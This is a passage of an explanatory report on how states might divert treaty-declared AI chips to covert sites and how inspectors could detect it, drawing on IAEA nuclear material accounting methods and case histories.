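# Diversion of declared AI chips to covert facilities, and how chip accounting would detect it

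## What declared chips are and how they could leave the accounts

In arms control, diversion is the secret removal of declared items from sites that inspectors monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects the world's civilian nuclear plants, has worked for decades to detect the diversion of uranium and plutonium. Researchers studying possible agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask how inspectors could detect the diversion of computer chips. A state might declare its chips under a treaty, move some to a secret site, and hide their absence with false records or fake hardware. Inspectors would use accounting to detect this, comparing the chips listed in the state's records with those physically present.

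### The chips, and why anyone would count them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Both tasks require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and an AI chip does thousands of them in parallel, while an ordinary processor does a few. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference for comparing chips. In their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their definition includes Google's TPUs and hardware that owners could repurpose for AI.

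States own many different chip models, so the draft counts them in H100-equivalents. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives it a rating of 15,824. Any other chip counts for its own rating divided by 15,824, so a chip rated twice as high counts as two. The unit leaves out memory, which also matters for training, though Scher and colleagues think it matters less than raw speed.

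Manufacturers commonly mount eight H100s in one server, and operators stack servers in racks and join them with fast cables. The data centre supplies electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 10 megawatts, or about a kilowatt per chip. To use diverted chips, a state would therefore need servers, power and cooling at the covert facility, and it would probably move whole servers.

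To check what people do with AI chips, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer counting the chips to searching for secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a search for a single giant building may miss it. Chips also come through a narrow supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. A chip is also a separate object that can carry a serial number, so a count can in principle be exact. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, must weigh and sample powders and liquids, and they call the difference between the books and the measurement "material unaccounted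 for".

### What a state would declare

A compute treaty is a hypothetical agreement between states to limit or monitor the use of AI chips. Most of the detailed proposals rely on a register that lists declared chips with their identifiers, models, locations and status. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included a registry of chip locations.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues describes the declaration rules in the most detail. Any group of linked chips above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed this threshold, but two would not. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would submit a register of its chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers (where they exist) and connections to one another, and it would update the register at least every 90 days.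 It would announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketches a similar system, in which data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites, elimination facilities (plants that destroy them) or, for a limited time, in transit between them.

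None of this is law. As of early December 2026, no compute treaty was in force, and governments were holding talks on other subjects. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two countries would start regular talks. Before their presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims were to avoid misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control, and create a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Limits on chips were not among them. At the meeting, the presidents reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains it, and TechRadar's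 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. President Trump also said at the summit that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which are older and narrower, have fared little better. In late November, countries meeting in Geneva extended them for two years without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) argues for a global agreement on AI limits but lists who would monitor it among the unanswered questions. The inspectorate described below is therefore hypothetical.

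### What counts as diversion

A state diverts chips when it secretly removes declared chips from monitored sites. Three similar offences are easy to confuse with diversion.

Smuggling chips past an export control is not necessarily diversion, because the chips may never have been on a treaty register. The United States restricts the sale of high-end Nvidia processors to China, and the Commerce Department has added limits on Chinese organisations that rent such processors in data centres abroad, as TechRadar reports. Renting is not diversion either, even if it counts as evasion, because no hardware moves.

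Secret production creates chips that were never registered. Baker describes how a state could under-report the output of known machines, hide extra machines in a known factory, or build a hidden factory. Even a perfect count of declared chips would not reveal this, so inspectors would look for it at factories and their suppliers.

Misuse in place is harder for a layman to see, because the chip stays in its declared slot while it trains a model that the treaty forbids. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checks that declared uses of chips are compliant from checks that there are no undeclared uses. Chip accounting helps with the second.

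If a state can take declared chips out of monitored facilities, its hidden computing capacity can grow again after inspectors first search for it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors need to make that search only once, when the agreement begins, provided they track every new chip into a monitored facility. Their argument holds only as long as the declared chips stay there.

The nuclear record suggests that a state might prefer to cheat by some means other than diverting declared chips. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to divert safeguarded material but never did, and the known scandals, in Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran, involved undeclared facilities. This evidence is limited, because a diversion that nobody noticed would not appear in the record.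 The comparison with chips is also imperfect, because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert factories cannot make frontier AI chips today. A state that wants a secret cluster and cannot make its own chips has to buy them illicitly, keep some back when the treaty starts, or take them from the declared stock.

### A million chips, ten thousand missing

Suppose a state declares one million identical H100-class chips, and the inspectorate wants to catch the loss of 10,000 of them within a year. These numbers are illustrative; no treaty or draft sets them. At eight chips per server, the declared stock fills 125,000 servers, and the missing chips would fill 1,250. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the missing chips would be worth a little over $300 million.

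The same draft would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It estimates that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed, would take two years to reach that limit. At the same efficiency, a state with 10,000 H100s would reach it in about 28 hours, and would reach 10^25 operations in about twelve days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives 10^25 operations as the approximate scale of the most powerful systems of 2024. Real clusters lose some speed to coordination, so these runs would take longer in practice, but the order of magnitude is what matters here.

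A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts, which is near the limit of what outsiders can spot. Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. If the state split the chips between several buildings, the accounts might be the best chance of noticing the diversion. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, the 10,000 figure would become outdated, because about 1,100 chips would do the same job after two years.

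### When the suspect keeps the records

In an ordinary stock audit, the auditor can check a company's claims against records kept by people who do not answer to the company. If a lorry disappears, there is a police report, a haulier's log and an insurance claim. Under a compute treaty, the suspect is the government, which licenses or owns the data-centre operators, commands the police who would investigate the missing lorry, and can tell the customs office what to write. Scher and Thiergart assume this adversary, a well-resourced state, and Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work against states determined to conceal a violation.

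A complete and consistent file proves little, because the state could have fabricated it. Inspectors need evidence that the state cannot easily fake, such as hardware they handle themselves, seals and cameras they control, and a chipmaker's records in another country. Insiders may also help. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices the scheme needs and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues warn that a determined state could stop employees from contacting the inspectorate, and suggest regular in-person interviews to address this.

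### Four false explanations

A diverted chip remains listed on the register. The state can justify removing the entry, which is called a write-off, or put something else in the chip's place. In practice, it has four ways to account for the chip.

The state can claim that the chip failed. Some chips do fail, so a single report isn't evidence of diversion, and the working chip might leave the building as a supposed repair. Inspectors can detect false failures from a failure rate higher than the same model has elsewhere, or from a shortage of dead chips with the right identifiers. The rule that broken chips count as working ones until their destruction is certified is meant to prevent this kind of diversion, because the state must still account for any chip it reports as failed.

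A country can claim to have scrapped a diverted chip, or to have lost it in a fire or flood. Baker gives the example of a false report that an elimination facility has melted chips. Such claims can be detected because there will be less scrap or debris than the claimed number of chips should leave.

A state can claim that the chip was lost or stolen in transit. Inspectors would then have a recorded departure with no matching arrival, and could check the claim against the route, vehicle and date. Advance notice of transfers helps them, but the draft by Scher and colleagues lets a state move chips first in an emergency and report the move as soon as practicable. A loss during a claimed emergency transfer would therefore deserve close scrutiny.

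The owner can also remove a declared chip without reporting any change and leave dummy hardware in its slot: an empty casing, a dead chip or a weaker one. The records will then match a quick count. But when an inspector tests the dummy, it will fail to calculate as fast as the chip it replaced or fail to give a valid proof of that chip's identity. The same trick figures in a US export-control case over servers made by Supermicro.

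### All at once or a little at a time

A state can take its 10,000 chips all at once. This abrupt diversion gives it the full cluster immediately, but inspectors should find the large shortfall at their next physical count unless dummies have replaced the missing chips. The state is then gambling that it can finish what it wants to do before the inspectors return, or before they have settled why chips are missing.

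Slow diversion spreads the same loss of 10,000 chips over a year, at about 830 a month or 27 a day, so no single day looks odd. Since 10,000 is one per cent of a million, a state that explained every missing chip as a failure would seem to have an annual failure rate one percentage point above the true one. Inspectors who judged each month separately could find nothing wrong all year. To detect the diversion, they would have to add up the months and compare the total with the number of failures expected from a good estimate of the true failure rate.

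Chips diverted evenly over a year provide, by the end of that year, only half the computing time they would have provided if they had all left on the first day, and the scheme needs people to falsify records every month. Slow diversion is still dangerous well before the year ends, because the first month's 830 chips could reach 10^24 operations in about two weeks at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume.

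## How nuclear inspectors judge missing material

For decades, nuclear inspectors have dealt with both patterns of theft, which the IAEA calls abrupt and protracted diversion. Much of its inspectors' arithmetic serves to distinguish theft from measurement error. Chip inspectors would avoid most of that error, but they would still have to decide how large a loss matters, how soon they must detect it, and how often they can accept falsely accusing an honest state. The IAEA has published its answers to these questions for nuclear material.

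### Significant quantities and deadlines

The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, which its Safeguards Glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for processing losses. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, which needs more work before it can be used in a weapon, it is the amount that contains 75 kilograms.

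The faster a state could turn the material into bomb parts, the sooner inspectors must notice a loss. The deadlines in the last column below come from the 2001 edition of the glossary. The IAEA applied them to any state where it had not yet ruled out secret nuclear activities, and it allowed more time for other states.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
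|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. A diverted chip needs no conversion at all.

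Some critics think the unit is too large. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, has argued that a competent weapon designer needs much less material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats the NRDC's proposal to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight, to one kilogram for plutonium. Any such threshold depends on a judgement about what the cheat could do with the material, and that judgement can go out of date.

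The IAEA also sets how likely its sampling should be to detect cheating. In 2001 it planned for a 90 per cent chance where it wanted a high level and 20 per cent where a low one would do; the 2022 edition adds a middle level of 50 per cent. Even at the low level, five visits give a 67 per cent chance of catching cheating that persists, if each visit is an independent check. For false alarms, the 2001 edition set a ceiling of 5 per cent, and the IAEA now gives 1 per cent as its example. It keeps the rate low because inspectors have to investigate every alarm.

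### The balance

Inspectors divide a nuclear site into areas and treat each one like a bank account. They need to be able to measure whatever enters or leaves an area and, when necessary, everything inside it. At the end of a period, commonly a year, the operator takes a physical inventory and the inspectors check it. They then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

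Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 300 and ships 290. Its books should show 510 kilograms. If the physical inventory totals 507, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms. MUF is negative when the inventory total is higher than the book figure.

Even when nothing has been diverted, a plant's material balance will almost never come to exactly zero. Scales drift, a sample may not represent its tank, powder sticks to the equipment, and operators have to estimate how much material has gone out with the waste. The IAEA's published figures for the expected error in closing a balance are 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel, 1 per cent for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 per cent for a waste store.

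### Where to put the alarm

If nobody had taken any material and the plant could repeat the same year many times, measurement error would scatter the MUF around zero in a bell curve, or normal distribution. The standard deviation, σ, measures the width of the curve, and about two-thirds of the results would fall within one σ of zero. Inspectors estimate σ by combining the errors of all the measurements in the balance.

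Inspectors then choose a threshold and raise an alarm when the material unaccounted for (MUF) exceeds it. In any bell curve, 5 per cent of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations (σ) above the centre, so a threshold of 1.645σ will trigger a false alarm at an honest plant about one year in twenty.

Now suppose that the operator has removed an amount L. The measurements are as good or bad as before, so the curve keeps its width, but its centre moves from zero to L. The chance of an alarm is the part of the moved curve that lies above the threshold:

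P(alarm) = Φ(L/σ − 1.645)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the thief takes exactly 1.645σ, the centre of the curve sits on the threshold and the chance of an alarm is one half. For the chance to reach 95 per cent, the centre has to sit another 1.645σ higher. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

The multiple depends on the standard. With the IAEA's 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the same 95 per cent chance of detection requires a loss of 3.97σ. With 5 per cent false alarms and a 90 per cent chance of detection, 2.93σ is enough. In each case the detectable loss is a few times σ, so it depends mostly on how well the plant can measure.

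### Eight tonnes of plutonium a year

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with the expected error of 1 per cent, σ is 80 kilograms, the alarm threshold is 132 kilograms, and the smallest reliably detectable annual loss is 263 kilograms, or nearly 33 significant quantities. The alarm would go off about 6 per cent of the time if someone stole one significant quantity, compared with 5 per cent if nothing were missing, so the annual balance is almost useless against a theft of that size.

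Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this criticism in 1990, when he calculated a figure of 246 kilograms for a plant the size of Rokkasho in Japan. Edwin Lyman, then a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, revisited Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) and found that it largely held. He wrote that the IAEA had once accepted that it could not catch the loss of one significant quantity at such plants, and had used a looser target based on the 3.29σ rule, which it later dropped. Some people saw dropping the target as a tightening of standards, but Lyman thought it might equally be a way of hiding an embarrassing number.

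*IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014), from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas at Austin, concluded that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material from fuel facilities in time. The project wanted governments to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, and Lyman had doubts about the plutonium industry too. But anyone who accepts the 1 per cent error will get about the same answer, whatever their politics.

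Lyman suggested that inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, just as travellers tolerate airport security. If the inspectorate accepted one every five years instead of every twenty, the smallest reliably detectable loss at the example plant would fall only from 263 to 199 kilograms, still about 25 significant quantities. To do much better, inspectors would have to reduce σ.

### Counting more often

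Since the error grows with the amount of material passing through the plant, inspectors can reduce it by closing the balance more often. The example plant handles 154 kilograms in a week. An error of one per cent is about 1.5 kilograms, so the smallest reliably detectable loss in a week is about 5 kilograms, less than one significant quantity. Miller showed that weekly inventories would catch the abrupt theft of 8 kilograms.

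Weekly tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year at a plant where no material was being diverted. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5 per cent, inspectors would have to allow only about 0.1 per cent per test. This would raise the detectable weekly loss to about 7.3 kilograms, still just under a significant quantity.

This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out the error in measuring the material inside the plant at the end of each week. Lyman points out that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, since the operator has to clean out the equipment, measure the contents and reconcile the records. No plant could do that every week and still operate, so operators estimate the material in tanks and pipes while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. Its accuracy depends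 on how good those estimates are.

Lyman took the unchanged 1 per cent figure as a sign that measurement had hardly improved between 1990 and 2001, and the IAEA's 2022 edition still gives 1 per cent. The lack of change is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agency set its expected errors in the 1970s as values that a normally run plant could achieve, and a well-run modern plant may do better.

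Defenders of the system also point to evidence from outside the accounts. Inspectors can seal a store and film its door, and an intact seal gives them some reason to believe that nothing has left. They can also use process monitoring, following the plant's operation through readings such as tank levels and flows. In *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, Burr and Hamada (2013) study process monitoring as a means of closing the balance more often. They also note that accounting is the only safeguards system whose benefits people routinely quantify. Seals and cameras may well add a great deal of protection, but nobody can easily say that they raise the chance of detection from 6 to 90 per cent.

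Another of Lyman's objections applies directly to a compute treaty. The team that designed the safeguards for Rokkasho said the most important factor in their success was "the open and full cooperation between all parties". A state that meant to cheat would not cooperate fully. The IAEA also had to share an on-site laboratory with the plant's operator, which gives the operator a chance to tamper with results. Lyman had seen no report on Rokkasho that claimed the system could meet the IAEA's detection goals.

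### Catching a slow thief

A thief who takes 8 kilograms from the example plant over a year removes about 150 grams a week. That is a tenth of the weekly σ, so no weekly test is likely to notice it. The natural remedy is to add up the weekly results, a sum the IAEA calls the cumulative MUF. Measurement errors raise the result in some weeks and lower it in others, while a theft always raises it, so the theft ought to stand out as the weeks go by.

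The trouble appears when one writes out the sum. The closing stock of one week is the opening stock of the next, so it enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and cancels:

(opening₁ + additions₁ − removals₁ − closing₁) + (closing₁ + additions₂ − removals₂ − closing₂) = opening₁ + additions₁ + additions₂ − removals₁ − removals₂ − closing₂

The 52 weekly balances add up to the annual balance. Weekly counting lets inspectors notice an abrupt theft sooner, but it does not by itself make the annual total more accurate.

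The accuracy of the total depends on whether the measurement errors are random or systematic. Random errors are independent from week to week, so they partly cancel. If all the error is random, σ for the year is the weekly figure multiplied by the square root of 52, or about 11 kilograms, and the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 36 kilograms, or four and a half significant quantities. But if an instrument always reads 1 per cent low, the error is systematic and adds up to 80 kilograms, and the smallest reliably detectable loss is again 263 kilograms. Repeating a measurement reduces only random error. A real plant has both kinds, and a small steady bias looks just like a small steady theft.

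Sequential tests try to do better than a single verdict at the end of the year. The inspectors keep a running score, and after each balance they update it:

new score = old score + MUF/σ − allowance

If the result is negative, they reset the score to zero, and if the score passes a fixed limit, they raise an alarm. The allowance keeps ordinary errors from building up. With common textbook settings (an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5), a steady loss of one σ per balance adds about half a point each time and sets off the alarm after roughly ten balances. But the thief who takes a tenth of a σ each week adds less than the allowance, so the score keeps falling back towards zero. The inspectors can set a smaller allowance, but then they must wait longer for an alarm or accept more false alarms.

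Successive balances are also not independent. If the operator overestimates this week's closing stock, this week's MUF comes out too low and next week's too high. Statisticians can transform the series so that each value contains only what could not be predicted from the earlier ones. Burr and Hamada compared a once-a-year cumulative test with more frequent tests on the transformed series, over periods of one and two years. They argue that when balances arrive often, inspectors should decide after each one whether to raise an alarm or continue testing. The transformation requires inspectors to know the size and correlation of the errors, and Burr and Hamada examined what happens when inspectors have only an estimate. The IAEA acknowledges that evaluators have traditionally treated their estimate of σ as the true value.

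A deeper problem is that the thief chooses the timetable. Inspectors don't know it in advance, so they can't design the best possible test for it. Instead, they run several tests at once, but a thief who knows which ones can look for a timetable that all of them are poor at detecting.

### Discrepancies in practice

The best-known discrepancies happened at plants where, as far as anyone has established, nobody stole anything. They show how long inspectors take to resolve a discrepancy.

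A plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan started work in 1988, and powder soon collected in its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle the material. Lyman recounts that the MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator could measure the stuck powder in place, but only with an uncertainty of about 15 per cent, or 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. Even if all 69 kilograms were in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not prove it. It asked the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator refused. After a campaign group made the dispute public in 1994, the operator shut the plant, spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

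The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the estimated amount reactor operators had sent it since 1977, a shortfall of nearly 3 per cent of everything the plant had handled. A few months later Japan said that 106 kilograms had gone out with liquid waste, 29 had been lost to radioactive decay, and 12 had stayed in the metal tubes that once held the fuel. That left 59 kilograms unexplained, or more than seven significant quantities. Lyman wondered how anyone could know the other figures so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. Japan's explanation may well be true, but nobody outside the plant could easily check it.

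An audit published in February 2005 showed a plutonium MUF of 29.6 kilograms at Sellafield, a nuclear complex in north-west England. The operator, BNFL, said the figure did not mean that any material had left the site, and praised the accounting at THORP, its reprocessing plant there. In May the public learned that a pipe at THORP had been leaking for about nine months. It had released 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kilograms of plutonium (nearly 24 significant quantities). The leak was beside one of the tanks in which staff measured incoming material.

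The leak was an accidental test of the accounts, and they gave the first warning. Several safety instruments were faulty, and in March 2005 the plant's safeguards staff noticed that they were measuring less material than the fuel should have contained. But by then the leak was eight months old, and the staff took another month to confirm it. The detection deadline for separated plutonium is one month. BNFL said afterwards that the accounts were not designed to track material in real time, but Lyman notes that BNFL and Euratom, the European inspectorate, had told an IAEA conference in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy at THORP was "fully operational". Euratom had independent access to the plant's data, but Lyman found no sign that its inspectors had noticed the leak any sooner.

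In a similar case in France, Euratom reported in 2002 that the MUF at a plutonium plant in Cadarache was unacceptable, and it did not accept the operator's explanation until 2004. Inspectors could not quickly tell in any of these cases whether the missing material was still on the site. They had to wait while the operator cleaned equipment, rechecked measurements or revised old estimates, and an operator hiding a diversion could use the same delay.

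### Whether any state has been caught

No state is known to have taken advantage of these weak accounts at large plants. Baker's 2023 search found no such diversion, and no known major failure of the strongest version of the system, in which inspectors can also look for undeclared sites. More recently, Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the IAEA's conclusion that safeguarded material in India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed in peaceful use. For the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, the agency concluded that the selected material had either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as their agreements allow.

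At the end of 2002 North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and then openly extracted plutonium from thousands of spent fuel rods that the inspectors had been monitoring, so there was no hidden diversion for accounting to detect. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. For the rest of that year inspectors could not verify a stock of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or about ten significant quantities. This was not evidence of diversion, but nobody could use the accounts to rule it out.

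It is hard to say how much material accounting contributed to this good record. The IAEA hopes that the risk of early detection deters states, but admits that it cannot really quantify the effect. States may also have preferred to build secret plants rather than divert declared material. Covert chipmaking is not yet an option, so the nuclear record offers little reassurance about chips.

### Items and bulk material

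The material discussed so far has been loose powder, liquid or gas, which the IAEA calls bulk material. The IAEA has a separate category for items, which are units that inspectors can identify one by one, such as a fuel assembly or a sealed drum. In an area that holds only items, the MUF should be exactly zero. Any other result means something is wrong, possibly just a bookkeeping mistake, and inspectors should investigate. The agency uses the statistical test only for bulk material.

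A chip counts as an item if inspectors can tell it from every other chip. The IAEA treats fuel pellets as bulk material, even though they are solid objects, because nobody tracks them individually. A crate of chips without serial numbers would be bulk material for the same reason.

Suppose a state declares one million chips, adds 100,000 new ones during the year and retires 30,000. The register should then show 1,070,000. If inspectors find only 1,060,000, then 10,000 chips are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the gap. If inspectors had to measure the stock as they measure plutonium, with a 1 per cent error, σ would be about 10,000 chips and the smallest loss they could reliably detect would be about 33,000. Exact counting therefore makes a goal of detecting 10,000 missing chips realistic.

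Even an exact count does not show where a missing item went. In 2000 the owner of the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut could not locate two spent fuel rods. Measurement error could not explain the loss, because the records listed two rods that were not in the storage pool. After a long search of the pool and of records some twenty years old, investigators concluded that the rods had most probably gone to a low-level waste site by mistake, but they could not prove it.

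When inspectors count exactly, an operator who diverts material has to make the books balance. The IAEA describes two ways to do this that carry over to chips. In one, which it calls diversion into D, the operator takes material from a container and leaves the records unchanged. An inspector can detect this only by measuring the container. With chips, the operator would replace the chip in a server slot with a dummy.

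The other way relies on what the agency calls MUF tuners. These are entries for discards, waste, losses or corrections that an operator can use to set the MUF to any value it likes, unless inspectors verify them. With chips, the tuners are the write-offs. If the state in the example removes 10,000 working chips and reports them as failed, its retirements rise from 30,000 to 40,000 and the balance becomes

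1,000,000 + 100,000 − 40,000 − 1,060,000 = 0

If an operator records diverted chips as scrapped, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero even though the chips are gone. Japan's revised figures for Tokai also reduced the MUF on paper, because each kilogram that Japan assigned to waste was subtracted from the unexplained gap. This does not suggest that Japan was hiding anything, but it shows why inspectors cannot accept waste entries without checking them.

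Inspectors who suspect that some write-offs are false would compare the 40,000 with the number they expect from an honest state, and their uncertainty about that number serves as σ. To detect 10,000 false write-offs with the same 5 per cent false alarms and 95 per cent chance of detection, they need 3.29σ to be no more than 10,000, so σ can be at most about 3,000 chips, or 0.3 per cent of the original million. Whether anyone can predict honest retirements that closely depends on how much is known about chip failures.

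Chip inspectors have one advantage over nuclear inspectors because they can ask to see failed chips, whereas plutonium in a tank of liquid waste is very hard to measure. The state in the example could produce the 30,000 chips that really failed, but it would have to forge the other 10,000 or explain why they no longer exist.

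## Setting a detection goal and opening the chip accounts

The significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, has a rough physical meaning, because a state with much less probably cannot make a bomb. Chips have no such threshold, because a thousand can do about the same work as ten thousand if their owner is willing to wait ten times as long. An inspectorate that wants a comparable figure for chips therefore has to base it on how much the missing chips could compute before anyone noticed they were gone.

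### From missing chips to training runs

The computation that goes into a training run is:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves on useful work. It is well below 100 per cent in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At a plausible 35 per cent, 10,000 H100s running for a year (31.5 million seconds) would perform

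10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

That is about 10^22 operations per chip per year, a handy figure for turning any treaty limit into a number of chips.

The result depends on what counts as an operation. On these assumptions, the 10,000 chips would need about 80 hours to reach 10^24 operations, compared with 28 hours on the assumptions of Scher and colleagues. They assume that chips run at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, and an H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A treaty would have to specify which kind of operation it counts.

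Developers seldom publish the computation behind their best models, so comparisons are rough. Scher and colleagues list estimates of about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025. The covert site could do more than twenty times as much in a year, but it probably could not match the computation behind the largest models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that xAI, a leading American developer, had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of that stock, used for three months at the same utilisation, would have performed about 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

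### What the treaty proposals would forbid

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits on training. One is the draft by Scher and colleagues. The others, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last two columns of the table apply the formula above to each limit.

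| Proposal | Ban on training above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 3.3 days | about 90 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 33 days | about 920 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 9 years | about 92,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 9 years | about 92,000 |

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, and so does the number of chips worth stealing. Under the strictest proposal, inspectors would need to notice about 90 missing chips in a million, while under the loosest, 10,000 stolen chips would take years to complete a forbidden run.

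In *A Narrow Path*, Miotti and colleagues also propose capping a cluster's computing speed at 10^19 operations a second, the top speed of about 10,100 H100s. The covert site in the example would fall just below that cap. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher. Both proposals would regulate smaller clusters too, starting at the equivalent of about 100 H100s for Miotti and colleagues and 1,000 for Aguirre.

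US export controls now include a comparable number. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce Department announced a rule in November 2026 with a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance for a data centre or linked group of data centres. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,824 units each. The department wants to stop companies in China and other restricted places from using advanced chips remotely, so it did not choose the threshold with a treaty in mind. Still, 760 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^24 operations in a year, close to the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

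### What outsiders could see without the accounts

An inspectorate might also base its goal on how large a secret site must be before someone can spot it from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the 10-megawatt limit for satellites comes from the cooling. A site of that size has to get rid of about 10 megawatts of heat, normally with cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. The chips fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks odd.

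At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators can cool a facility with the same air-cooled units that stand outside hospitals and hotels. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. There are also many more places to check at these sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a satellite-image classifier tested by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies might do better. A state hiding a site would also try to disguise it, and they conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites are therefore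 a useful second check on a large loss, but inspectors should not rely on them to catch one that the accounts have missed.

### Choosing the goal

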